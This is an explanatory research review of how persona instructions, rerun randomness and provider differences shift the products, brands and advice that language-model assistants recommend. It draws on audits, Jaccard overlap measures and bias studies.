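# How much persona instructions change what language models recommend, compared with rerun variation and provider differences

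## Background: why the same request gets different recommendations

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text a small piece at a time. People ask these assistants for facts and drafts, and also for advice on which phone to buy, which university to apply to or which scholars to read on a subject. Requests for product and service recommendations made up roughly 2% of conversations in the largest published measurement of ChatGPT use, from 2025, according to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026). That paper audits the shopping advice from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the generated summaries in many Google searches).

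Someone who makes the same request twice may get two different lists of recommendations. Two people may also get different lists if they describe themselves differently or use different companies' assistants. Following a request through the system helps explain why.

### From prompt to answer

The main part of a request is the user message, which the person types. The app's developer, or the company that runs the assistant, often writes a system prompt that comes before it and supplies context and instructions. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for sending requests to Claude, gives a goal or a role as typical contents. In an example from Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the system prompt describes the model as a coding assistant specializing in Python, and the user message asks how to sort a list of dictionaries. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* gives a developer's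 instructions precedence over a user's when the two conflict.

Many assistants can also search the web before they answer. In the standard setup that OpenAI documents for developers, search is optional and depends on the content of the prompt. The search results become part of the model's input, but most of the sources don't appear in the answer. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent shopping questions through OpenAI's API (which software developers use instead of the chat window), searches returned an average of 37 pages per request, and the answers cited about three of them.

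The model writes its answer one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Suppose an answer about business software has reached the words "The best option is", and the probabilities for the next token are 0.5 for Salesforce, 0.3 for HubSpot and 0.2 for Zoho. (The figures are invented, and each name counts as one token for simplicity.) About half of the runs that reach this point will continue with Salesforce. Each draw also affects later ones, because the model computes the next probabilities from the text so far. An answer that opens with HubSpot may go on to HubSpot's closest rivals, so one early draw can change several later items.

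A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes, and at T = 0.5 the three probabilities above become 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. In theory, as T approaches 0 the most likely token is chosen every time, but Anthropic warned developers in its documentation that even temperature 0 does not make results fully deterministic. On several newer models, developers cannot change the setting at all. The setting has no effect on Claude Sonnet 5, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, and Moonshot AI sets it to a fixed value on its model Kimi K2.6. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer who tried a value of 0.1 on a GPT-5 model posted an error message saying that only the default of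 1 was allowed. Anyone who audits such models therefore has to measure the randomness because they cannot turn it down.

### One request, three sources of variation

Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) open their audit of brand recommendations, *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, with a request for the best customer relationship management (CRM) software. They point out that very different buyers ask assistants this.

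Persona conditioning means adding text that specifies who is asking, or who the model is to be, while keeping the request the same. For example, the buyer might add "I'm a solo founder." The model then computes its probabilities from a different text, and free or inexpensive products may move up the list. A procurement executive at a large company might see Salesforce, SAP and Oracle instead.

If the buyer sends the same prompt to the same model again with the same settings, any difference between the two answers is rerun variation. Some of it comes from the random choice of tokens and some from the search, which can return different pages the second time. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) repeated identical prompts on four AI search engines within 24 hours. On average, only 32% to 43% of the sources cited in either of two answers appeared in both, depending on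 the market.

Finally, the buyer can put the question to another company's model, which comes with that company's default settings, system prompt and search tool. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, point out that users encounter all of these as one bundle. A difference between providers is therefore a difference between whole bundles, and it does not show which component caused it. In an example Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give from another market, Google's AI Overview named the Oppo Find X9 Ultra as the phone with the best camera, while ChatGPT named the iPhone 17 Pro Max.

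In that example, ChatGPT may favour Apple's phone, or a second try might have produced the Oppo. An answer *y* is a draw from a distribution P(*y* | *s*, *u*, *w*), where *s* is the system prompt, *u* the user message and *w* whatever the web search returned. A persona changes *s* or *u*. A rerun keeps P, *s* and *u* the same and takes a new draw, often with a new *w*. A change of provider replaces P, and usually *s* and *w* as well. Answers under two personas, or from two providers, are also separate draws, so with one answer per condition nobody can tell how much of the difference is chance.

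The wording of the request also has to stay fixed. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) found that changes as slight as replacing "best CRM" with "top CRM" can substantially alter which brands a model recommends.

### Many acceptable answers

If a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers "Canberra" nine times and "Sydney" once, a researcher can score "Sydney" as a mistake. But a request for the best CRM has no single correct answer. Salesforce and HubSpot are both defensible choices, and omitting one of them doesn't make a list wrong. Researchers therefore need to study the distribution of recommended items, measuring how often each brand appears across many answers and how those frequencies change with the persona or provider.

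This affects how far earlier research on personas applies to recommendations. Jack and colleagues cite a study of 2,410 factual questions in which adding a persona to the system prompt did not reliably improve accuracy. Personas could still have a large effect on recommendations, because the choice among acceptable answers can change a great deal without changing accuracy, and factual tests hardly measure that choice.

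To separate a pattern from a fluke, a researcher has to repeat a query and pool many responses. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which proposes a protocol for brand audits, notes that one response may contain five brands and another fifteen. Schulte and colleagues similarly advise marketers to treat a brand's visibility in AI search as a distribution rather than rely on a single measurement.

### Recommendation sets and Jaccard similarity

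To compare answers, auditors usually reduce each one to its recommendation set, the items it recommends with order ignored. They then compute the Jaccard similarity of two sets, which is the number of items the sets share divided by the number of items in either:

J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

Suppose one answer recommends brands A, B, C and D, and another recommends A, B, E and F. They share two of the six brands named, so their Jaccard similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. Identical sets score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0.

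In the example, each answer shares half its brands with the other, yet the score is a third. Two lists of *n* items that share *k* score *k*/(2*n* − *k*), so replacing one item in a four-item list lowers the score from 1 to 0.60, and replacing three lowers it to 0.14. A difference in length also lowers the score. If one answer lists five brands and the next lists the same five plus ten more, the score is 5/15, or 0.33, although the second answer dropped nothing.

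Inconsistent product names can make recommendations look more different than they are. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues counted "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products, so they describe their overlaps as lower bounds. Schulte and colleagues avoided most of this problem by matching answers against a prepared list of 32 to 51 brands per market. Because Jaccard similarity ignores rank, they also computed rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of a list. In the truncated form they used, two identical five-item lists would score only about 0.41, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the lists differ.

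A recommendation set can also come from a pool of answers, such as everything a model recommends over ten runs. Pooling can greatly change the similarity score even when the model's answers are equally random. If a model recommends two brands each time, picked at random from the same four, two single answers have an average Jaccard similarity of 0.39. Two pools of ten answers each will almost certainly both contain all four brands, which gives a similarity of 1.

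### Detecting an effect and weighing it

To tell whether a persona or a provider changes recommendations beyond chance, auditors need a baseline overlap from reruns. In *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), the recommendation sets of two companies' models had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.35, compared with 0.50 to 0.61 for reruns of the same model, so switching companies changed the list more than rerunning did. In the audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, ChatGPT's answers to a repeated question overlapped by only 0.178, which was not significantly different from its overlap with AI Overviews. Low overlap between two assistants is weak evidence of a provider difference when reruns of one of them overlap just as little.

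How much of the variation an effect accounts for is a different question from whether the effect is real, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose Salesforce appears in 70% of answers to one persona and 60% of answers to another. With ten runs per persona, the ten-point gap is less than half its standard error (the typical size of a chance error in the estimate), so it can't be distinguished from chance. With 1,000 runs per persona, the gap is nearly five standard errors, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. The effect is the same size in both cases. If the two personas are equally common, the variance of whether Salesforce appears is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, and the difference between the personas contributes 0.05² = 0.0025 of it. The persona's variance share, the fraction of the total variance it accounts for, is therefore about 1% regardless of the number of runs.

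Even if the persona explains only a small share of the variation in whether Salesforce appears, a difference of ten percentage points over millions of requests would matter a good deal to the company. But a person comparing two answers would be wrong to attribute the difference to the persona, since nearly all of that variation occurs between runs with the same persona.

Haase and colleagues found this pattern in real data, though on a creative task rather than recommendations. They gave 12 models ten versions of a prompt asking for uses of a plastic bottle, and collected 100 answers for each combination of model and prompt. The prompt version had a statistically significant effect on the number of ideas per answer (p < .001) but accounted for 4.22% of the variance, compared with 33.70% for repeated runs of the same prompt on the same model and 51.25% for the choice of model. The prompts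 did not ask for more or fewer ideas, which partly explains the low figure. For originality, prompts accounted for more of the variance (36.43%) than repeated runs did (10.56%). The share due to the prompt therefore depends on which feature of the answer a researcher measures, even within one experiment.

Jack and colleagues found that personas affected brand recommendations in all three model configurations they tested. They reported the effect as a drop in Jaccard similarity, not as a share of variance.

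## Persona instructions: who the model is told to be, and who is asking

In that audit, each persona was a one-sentence self-description beginning "I'm a", which Jack and colleagues put in front of each request without changing the rest of the prompt. Other researchers tell the model to be someone ("You are a lawyer"), or give it only hints about the user, such as a first name. Researchers call all of these personas, but they can affect answers quite differently, and which part of the prompt they are in can also matter.

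### Three kinds of persona

An assigned role gives the model a persona. For example, a request for CRM software might begin "You are a procurement consultant." That sentence gives no information about the buyer, so a solo founder and a bank would both get a consultant's list of CRM products.

A stated user identity describes the person asking. Users write it in the first person ("I'm a solo founder"), while developers can write, for example, "You are talking to a solo founder" or "The user is a solo founder." *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) used the third-person form for hotel choices, describing one user as on a business trip at the company's expense and the other as a student travelling the world on a tight budget.

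An implicit cue, such as the user's name, dialect or earlier messages, gives evidence of who is asking without stating it. If someone asks how to register a one-person company and later asks for CRM software, the second request probably comes from a solo founder.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared stated identities with implicit cues in requests for health, salary and legal advice. One request asks whether to see a doctor about two days of unexplained weight loss. To signal that the user was Black, the researchers added a memory note that said so or gave the name Tyrone, rewrote "I have had" as "I done had", or put an earlier conversation with a Black user before the request.

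The results don't fit well with the idea that an implicit cue works as a weaker version of a stated identity. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified Black users in 99.3% of the prompts that stated their race. The figure was 9.7% for dialect, under 2% for earlier conversations and between 8.6% and 35.6% for names, depending on the list. But a cue could change the advice even when the model didn't infer the user's race from it. OLMo-2, a small open model, never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet it had the largest dialect effects of the three models in the study.

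The type of cue mattered more than the group. The changes in advice for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98 under the same type of cue, while the changes for one group under different types of cue had a correlation of only about 0.66. An audit that uses names may therefore reach conclusions that don't hold for users who state their identity. Jack and colleagues name a study of university and neighbourhood recommendations as their closest precedent, and that study used both explicit and implicit disclosure.

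### System prompt or user message

Each kind of persona can go in the system prompt or in the user message. The developer of a legal app would normally put "You are a lawyer" in the system prompt, and a user would type "I'm a tenant." But an app can also copy facts about the user into the system prompt from an account profile or memory of past conversations. According to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), most platforms instruct their models to conceal the system prompt, so the user may never learn that the app did this.

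A persona might have a stronger effect in the system prompt, which takes precedence, or in the user message, which comes later and contains the request. In the user message, it may also look like a fact that the user wants the answer to reflect.

*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters if a user's identity is stated in the system prompt or in the user message. It used six commercial models, a larger and a smaller one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 50 demographic descriptors covering ethnicity, politics, religion, union membership, health, sex and sexual orientation. A control condition left the descriptor out. Two further conditions replaced it with implicit cues, which were likes, habits and values that GPT-4o had associated with the group. The temperature was 0 throughout.

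In the first task, each model wrote 200-word descriptions of all 50 groups for each of the 50 audiences, and a classifier scored the descriptions for negative sentiment. For each group, the researchers subtracted the lowest score that any audience received from the highest. (If descriptions of centrists scored 0.1 for one audience, 0.8 for another and something in between for the rest, the range would be 0.7.) They averaged these ranges over the 50 groups, and then subtracted the user-message average from the system-prompt average:

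| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini: −0.003 | GPT-4o: 0.127 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.335 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B: 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 0.197 |

A positive gap means the descriptions varied more with the audience when the persona was in the system prompt. Five of the six models had a positive gap, and each company's larger model had the larger one. With implicit cues, the gaps fell to 0.109 and 0.166 for the two Claude models, and to −0.041 and 0.042 for the two Gemini models.

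The text itself could change a lot. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as defenders of an unequal status quo. When it identified the user as a nationalist, the model described centrists as people without the courage to stand up for the nation. When the same identities were in the user message instead, the model wrote two similar and fairly neutral descriptions of centrists as people who borrow ideas from both sides.

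The second task was closer to a recommendation. In each of 40 scenarios, ranging from loans to disaster relief, the models ranked four cases by priority for a scarce resource. In the organ transplant scenario, case A was the most urgent, B was the best match for the organ, C had waited longest and D would have little support after surgery. The persona described the person asking for the ranking and had nothing to do with the patients.

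The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's τ. Without ties, this is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. When the system prompt said that the user was Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the transplant cases A, C, B, D. When the user message said so instead, the model ranked them A, B, C, D. Only B and C changed places, so five of the six pairs kept their order and τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

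Across all the scenarios, stating an identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the no-persona baseline than stating it in the user message for five of the six models. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the exception. The gap can't have been large, because Neumann and colleagues also say that the rankings departed from the baseline by comparable amounts under the two placements. The two placements also produced different rankings from each other. Implicit cues generally moved rankings further than stated identities did, the reverse of the pattern in the descriptions.

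The conditions differed in wording as well as placement. The user message introduced the persona with only "I am". The system prompt used "You are talking to" and added an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction would probably strengthen a persona wherever it appeared. It may also be why some models wrote as if they belonged to the group, with openings such as "As someone living with a chronic condition".

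The rankings also lack a rerun baseline. Each condition has 2,000 rankings, one for each combination of 50 personas and 40 scenarios, and the control condition has one per scenario. Some of the disagreement between placements may therefore be rerun variation, even at temperature 0. This matters less for the finding that system prompts moved rankings further, since chance affects both placements.

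### Other tests of placement

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, reached the opposite conclusion about placement. They put 1,666 questions to seven models with six kinds of cue for the user's age, gender or ethnicity. The cues included names and stated identities, each tested in both the system prompt and the user message. Stated identities in the user message produced significant differences between groups in 20 of 24 combinations of task and attribute, while names in the system prompt did so in only one. That comparison changes both the cue and its position, but the researchers conclude that user messages generally had the stronger effect and note that this contradicts Neumann and colleagues. The extra instruction in the earlier study could explain much of the disagreement.

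The effect of placement may also differ between models. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) moved the same block of rules, which contained no persona, between the two positions. With 160 rules, putting them in the user message raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for a Qwen model, but lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash. Placement made no detectable difference for Claude Sonnet 5.

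The effect of an assigned role also varies between models. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), a system prompt gave two models the role of a librarian, and the user asked for code. Only one of them changed its behaviour to fit the role.

### Personas and accuracy

Much of the earlier research tested whether personas made models more accurate. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) is the study of 2,410 factual questions that Jack and colleagues cite. The questions covered 26 subjects and came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The study tested 162 roles, from mother to software engineer, on nine open models from four families. It assigned each role to the model in some prompts ("You are a lawyer") and to the user in others ("You are talking to a fireman").

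Most roles had no significant effect on accuracy compared with giving no role, a few lowered it, and none significantly improved it. Describing the audience worked slightly better than assigning the model a role, and the difference was statistically significant.

Later work on assigned roles is somewhat less favourable. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert roles lowered accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest descriptions and to 66.3% with the longest. On MT-Bench, where another model grades written answers out of ten, expert roles lowered coding scores by 0.65 points and raised scores for extracting information by the same amount. A "Safety Monitor" role raised the share of harmful requests that a model refused on one test from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues argue that roles help with style, format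 and refusals but interfere with recalling facts.

They also found that models trained on another model's worked reasoning improved overall with any persona, whether or not its expertise matched the question, so the gain for those models seems to come from the added text rather than the role. Comparing a persona with no persona can't separate these two effects, which is one reason to compare personas with each other, as the brand audit does.

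*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) found that persona variables explain less than about 10% of the variance in annotations. This often-cited result is easy to misread because the annotations came from people, not language models. People had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony, and the researchers used regression to measure how well the raters' demographics, attitudes and behaviour predicted their ratings. The share of variance explained ranged from 0.5% to 10.6% across ten datasets, compared with 71.9% for votes in the 2012 US presidential election.

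The 10% figure describes how much people's traits predict their opinions about a text. It doesn't measure how much a persona changes a model's output or limit how much a list of brands can change.

Hu and Collier then put these traits into prompts and asked models to predict how each person had rated a text. This is closer to an assigned role than to a stated user identity, because the model has to answer as the person would. The predictions improved modestly. On the irony dataset, where traits explained about 9% of the variance in people's ratings, adding them to the prompt raised the variance explained by the models' predictions by an average of one percentage point.

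Results are not much different for newer models. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) removed each question's average answer and measured how much of the remaining variation between people the models could reproduce. With a full persona, the paper's main configuration recovered 4.44 percentage points of the human variance, GPT-5 recovered 2.19 and Gemini 3 Pro recovered 2.81. These low figures don't rule out large shifts in recommendations, because a persona can change an answer without bringing it closer to that of the person it describes.

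### A knowledge test and a salary question

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) tried similar personas on a knowledge test and a request for advice. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B. The personas specified sex (male or female), ethnicity (Asian, Black, Hispanic or White) or migrant status (expatriate, migrant or refugee).

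For the knowledge test, the system prompt assigned the persona to the model, as in "You are a migrant." Each model answered 100 MMLU questions in each of 18 subjects. The researchers compared every pair of personas within each category, 720 comparisons in all, and found five significant differences in accuracy. Two remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked the models whether a user's answer to a test question was right. Here the system prompt stated the user's identity, and they compared only men and women. They found more significant differences than in the first experiment, and in every one the models accepted women's answers, including wrong ones, more often than men's.

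For the salary advice, users stated their identity in their message ("I am a Hispanic person") and asked what salary to request as an opening offer when applying for a specialist job in Denver. The job was junior or senior, in one of five fields, and the researchers collected 30 answers for each combination at a temperature of 0.6. Of 400 pairs of personas, 111 (27.8%) received significantly different advice. GPT-4o mini had the fewest such pairs, at 21 of 100, and Mixtral had the most, at 34. Women often got lower figures than men, and refugees mostly got lower figures than expatriates.

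The researchers then combined the traits with the highest average salaries into one persona and those with the lowest into another. The "Male Asian expatriate" received significantly higher salary figures than the "Female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons. This pair was the most extreme available, so the result is weak evidence about typical users.

These counts measure how often a difference was distinguishable from rerun variation, not its size in dollars. For scale, Weeber and colleagues found that stating an older age raised salary recommendations by up to $5,000 on average.

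Some of the contrast between five differences in 720 and 111 in 400 comes from the design. The two experiments differed in more than the task, because the knowledge test used an assigned role in the system prompt and the salary question used a stated identity in the user message. The statistical tests also differed in sensitivity. With 100 questions per subject, the exact form of the accuracy test can't reach the usual 5% significance threshold unless two personas' scores differ by at least six points. Thirty tightly clustered salary figures can reveal a much smaller relative difference.

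The weak effect on accuracy is still believable, because Zheng and colleagues found a similar result with more questions and many more roles. The salary result is also hard to attribute to chance. If personas had no effect, about 20 of the 400 comparisons would have been significant at the 5% level.

### Why accuracy can stay still while advice moves

Part of the explanation is how close the model's options are in probability. Suppose the correct option in a multiple-choice question has a probability of 0.9, and a persona lowers it to 0.8. At a low temperature the model still picks that option almost every time, and its score doesn't change. Now suppose that four CRM products have probabilities of 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20 of being named first. The same 0.1 shift, from the first product to the last, makes the last one the most likely to be named first.

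Average accuracy also hides changes in individual answers. If a role corrects 50 of 2,410 answers and makes 50 others wrong, accuracy stays the same although 100 answers have changed. Zheng and colleagues found signs of this. Accuracy rose significantly when they took the best role for each question, but they found no method that reliably predicted which role that would be. The rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because picking the best of 162 attempts would raise accuracy even if the roles only added noise.

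With recommendations, gains and losses don't cancel, because every brand that enters or leaves the list lowers the Jaccard similarity. The persona can also be relevant in a way that it isn't in a chemistry question, since a company's size affects which software suits it. (Whether a particular shift is desirable is a separate matter, and a lower salary figure for women plainly isn't.)

Measured persona effects seem to depend on whether several answers are acceptable and whether the measure can detect a move from one to another. Personas can affect closed tasks as well as open-ended ones. The salary question was closed, because the model had to reply with a single number. Weeber and colleagues also found significant differences between groups in 10 of 18 comparisons for yes-or-no medical advice, and in 6 of 18 for judging whether medical claims were true. Their one open-ended task, writing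 about political issues, had only 3 of 18, but they reduced each text to a stance on a five-point scale, which would miss most changes in content.

### From user messages to system prompts

The brand audit stated the user's identity in the user message and kept the same system prompt template for every persona. Jack and colleagues present this as a stand-in for the many ways an assistant can learn who is asking, including system prompts, earlier messages and account data. That is a reasonable way to run an audit, but identity information from those other sources may have a different effect. A shopping app that writes "The user is a small-business owner" into its system prompt could see a larger or smaller shift in brands than the audit found. The placement studies' results conflict even on the direction of the difference, so there is no general rule for adjusting the audit's figure. The app's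 developer would need to repeat the measurement with the app's own model and system prompt. The audit is an even weaker guide to assigned roles such as "You are a procurement consultant", because it did not test any.

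## Rerun variation: how much answers change by chance

To judge a persona effect, a researcher first needs to know how much answers vary when nothing in the prompt changes, and why.

### Sampling, arithmetic and search

One cause of this variation is that the software deliberately draws each token at random. Many systems limit the draw with nucleus sampling, which keeps only the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. For example, if the probabilities were 0.5 for Salesforce, 0.3 for HubSpot and 0.2 for Zoho, a threshold of 0.8 would remove Zoho and rescale the other two to 0.625 and 0.375, so the answer could still be either Salesforce or HubSpot.

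The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which repeats the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain that a run is reproducible if the seed, the model, its input and the numerical environment stay the same. Customers of commercial services can rarely keep all four fixed. Small differences can also grow when the model uses tools. One different token may change a search query, which brings back different pages and therefore different candidates for the list.

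At temperature 0, the software takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random. Answers can still differ because the scores can change slightly. Computers round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101.

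A model's scores come from a huge number of such additions. Providers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can affect the order of the additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how this changes the last digits of the scores, which is enough to change the chosen token when two candidates are nearly tied. Every later token then depends on that choice. Near-ties are probably common in recommendations, where several brands may be about equally good.

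The user can't control the batch, because it depends on how busy the service is. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, who consider this varying load the main reason that nearly all such services give inconsistent results. To fix this, they use replacement operations that add numbers in the same way at any batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building these operations into SGLang, an open system for running models, but customers of a commercial service depend on the provider to install them.

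*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at temperature 0. The answer diverged from the original at the 58th token when the prompt ran in a batch of eight copies, but matched it in batches of 32 and 128. One prompt can't show how often this happens, and the rate depends partly on the number format. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Results varied substantially with BF16, a compact 16-bit format, and hardly at all with the more precise 32-bit format.

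Web search adds its own variation. For *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) sent the same consumer queries to Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Gemini once a day for nine days, and also at ten-minute intervals. The cited sources changed between samples. Sielinski compared checksums (short codes computed from a page's content) and found that the cited pages had mostly stayed the same, so the variation came mainly from the answer engines rather than changes to the web.

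It is less clear how much of this reaches the recommendations. In Amplifying's *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing*, ChatGPT's answers to repeated product queries had a Jaccard similarity of 0.144 when it searched the web and 0.312 when it relied on its training data. Searching may cause the lower similarity, but ChatGPT may also search more often for products on which opinion is less settled.

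### The baseline for brand recommendations

The most useful measurement for judging persona effects is the rerun baseline from the paraphrase study by Jack and colleagues, who needed it to tell how much rewording mattered. They sent 50 commercial prompts to GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each at low and high reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model works through a problem before answering). Each of these four model cells answered every prompt 30 times within one day, for 6,000 runs in total, and every run could use the provider's own search tool.

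| Average Jaccard similarity between reruns | GPT-5.4 mini, low | GPT-5.4 mini, high | Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | Claude Sonnet 4.6, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brands recommended | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| All brands mentioned | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Website domains retrieved | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

To get these scores, the researchers compared every pair of the 30 answers to each prompt (435 pairs), then averaged the overlap over those pairs and across the 50 prompts. Pools of several answers would usually overlap more than single answers do. Two six-brand lists that share four brands score 0.50, and two four-brand lists that share three score 0.60. So for lists of equal length, between a quarter and a third of the brands change from one run to the next. Jack and colleagues put the turnover at 33% to 38%, but their own conversion formula gives 24% to 33%.

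The range doesn't apply to every kind of recommendation. In the shopping audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, which compared individual products, ChatGPT's repeated answers had an overlap of only 0.178.

Some of the variation may also come from the measurement. Two other language models judged each answer, and a brand counted as recommended only if both listed it. The two judges' lists of recommended brands for the same answer had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.65 to 0.67. A borderline brand could therefore be counted in one run but not the next even if both answers treated it alike, which would make the models look less consistent than they are.

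Jack and colleagues argue that steadier search results lead to steadier recommendations, and they say that Sonnet at high effort had the highest overlap on both. Their table contradicts this, because Sonnet's retrieved domains overlapped more at high effort than at low effort, but its recommendations overlapped slightly less. The pattern holds between the two models, but they differ in many other ways. At high effort, Sonnet consulted largely the same websites each time, but the brands it recommended varied more than the websites did, so much of the variation probably arises after the search or from different pages on the same sites.

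More reasoning didn't make the recommendations noticeably more repeatable. Going from low to high effort raised the overlap by 0.04 for GPT-5.4 mini and lowered it by 0.02 for Sonnet. Jack and colleagues attribute only +0.005 and −0.015 of these changes to effort itself, but don't explain how they isolated that part. The small effect makes sense if extra reasoning mainly helps a model converge on a correct answer, since a request for the best CRM doesn't have one.

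The overlap between low-effort and high-effort answers is hard to reconcile with the table. It was 0.59 for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.64 for Sonnet, higher than the overlap between reruns at either setting. If every figure is an average over single runs, this shouldn't happen except through sampling error, because answers from two settings can't resemble each other more than the answers within each setting do. The cross-effort figures were probably calculated differently, so they aren't good evidence about effort.

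All 6,000 runs also took place on a single day. *The Dice Roll Method* warns that providers can change batching, routing or safety layers without changing a model's version name. If an audit collects one persona's answers on Monday and another's on Friday, such a change could look like a persona effect, and the one-day baseline wouldn't reveal it. Alternating the conditions, as Jack and colleagues did with their model cells, avoids most of the problem.

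### Six hundred volunteers

A much-quoted experiment tested the same thing through the ordinary chat products. Rand Fishkin of SparkToro, an audience-research company, ran it in late 2025 with Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, which sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, about 600 volunteers pasted 12 prompts, word for word, into ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI and sent back the answers. The prompts asked for recommendations on topics such as chef's knives, cancer hospitals and science fiction novels. Each prompt was run 60 to 100 times per platform, for a total of 2,961 runs, and SparkToro standardized the brand names in the answers.

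When asked the same question again, ChatGPT and Google's AI each gave the same list less than 1% of the time, and Claude did so only slightly more often. In SparkToro's *Office Hours* (2026), a recorded talk, Fishkin said that a user would have to ask Google's AI 124 times to get the same list twice, and 1,429 times to get it in the same order. These look like the odds that any two answers match. If the chance is 1 in 124 for each pair, a set of 14 answers, which contains 91 pairs, would include a repeated list about half the time.

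An average overlap of 0.50 to 0.61 is compatible with lists that almost never repeat exactly. If a market has ten brands and each has an independent 70% chance of appearing in any answer, two answers will have an average Jaccard similarity of 0.54, in the middle of the range that Jack and colleagues measured. The probability that both answers include a given brand or both omit it is 0.58, so the probability that they match on all ten is 0.58 to the tenth power, or roughly 1 in 230. The rate of exact matches is therefore a poor measure of how much two lists have in common.

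How often a brand appeared was much more stable than the list around it. ChatGPT named City of Hope, a cancer hospital, in 69 of 71 answers, but put it first in only about a third of them. The three most frequent brands for a prompt appeared in an average of 64% of ChatGPT's answers, 68% of Google's and 73% of Claude's. These frequencies depended more on the market than on the tool. Across all the tools, a request for Volvo dealerships in Los Angeles produced nine names, while a request for science fiction novels produced more than 200. When 142 people each wrote their own request for headphones, Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple still appeared in 55% to 77% of the 994 answers.

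The experiment doesn't measure rerun variation alone, though. The volunteers used their normal settings because the team wanted to capture real-world variation, so two people who pasted in the same words may have sent the model quite different inputs. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) found that the same model can respond differently to a prompt depending on whether it is sent from a logged-in session or without any user data. ChatGPT can draw on stored memories and Gemini on search history. If a stored memory said that a volunteer cooks professionally, it would act as an implicit persona when she asked about chef's knives. Location and subscription level could matter too.

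The experiment in Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* can't separate personalization from chance, because it didn't compare repeated answers within one account with answers from different accounts. The article nonetheless presents it as the first to put numbers on the claim that personalization drives AI answers.

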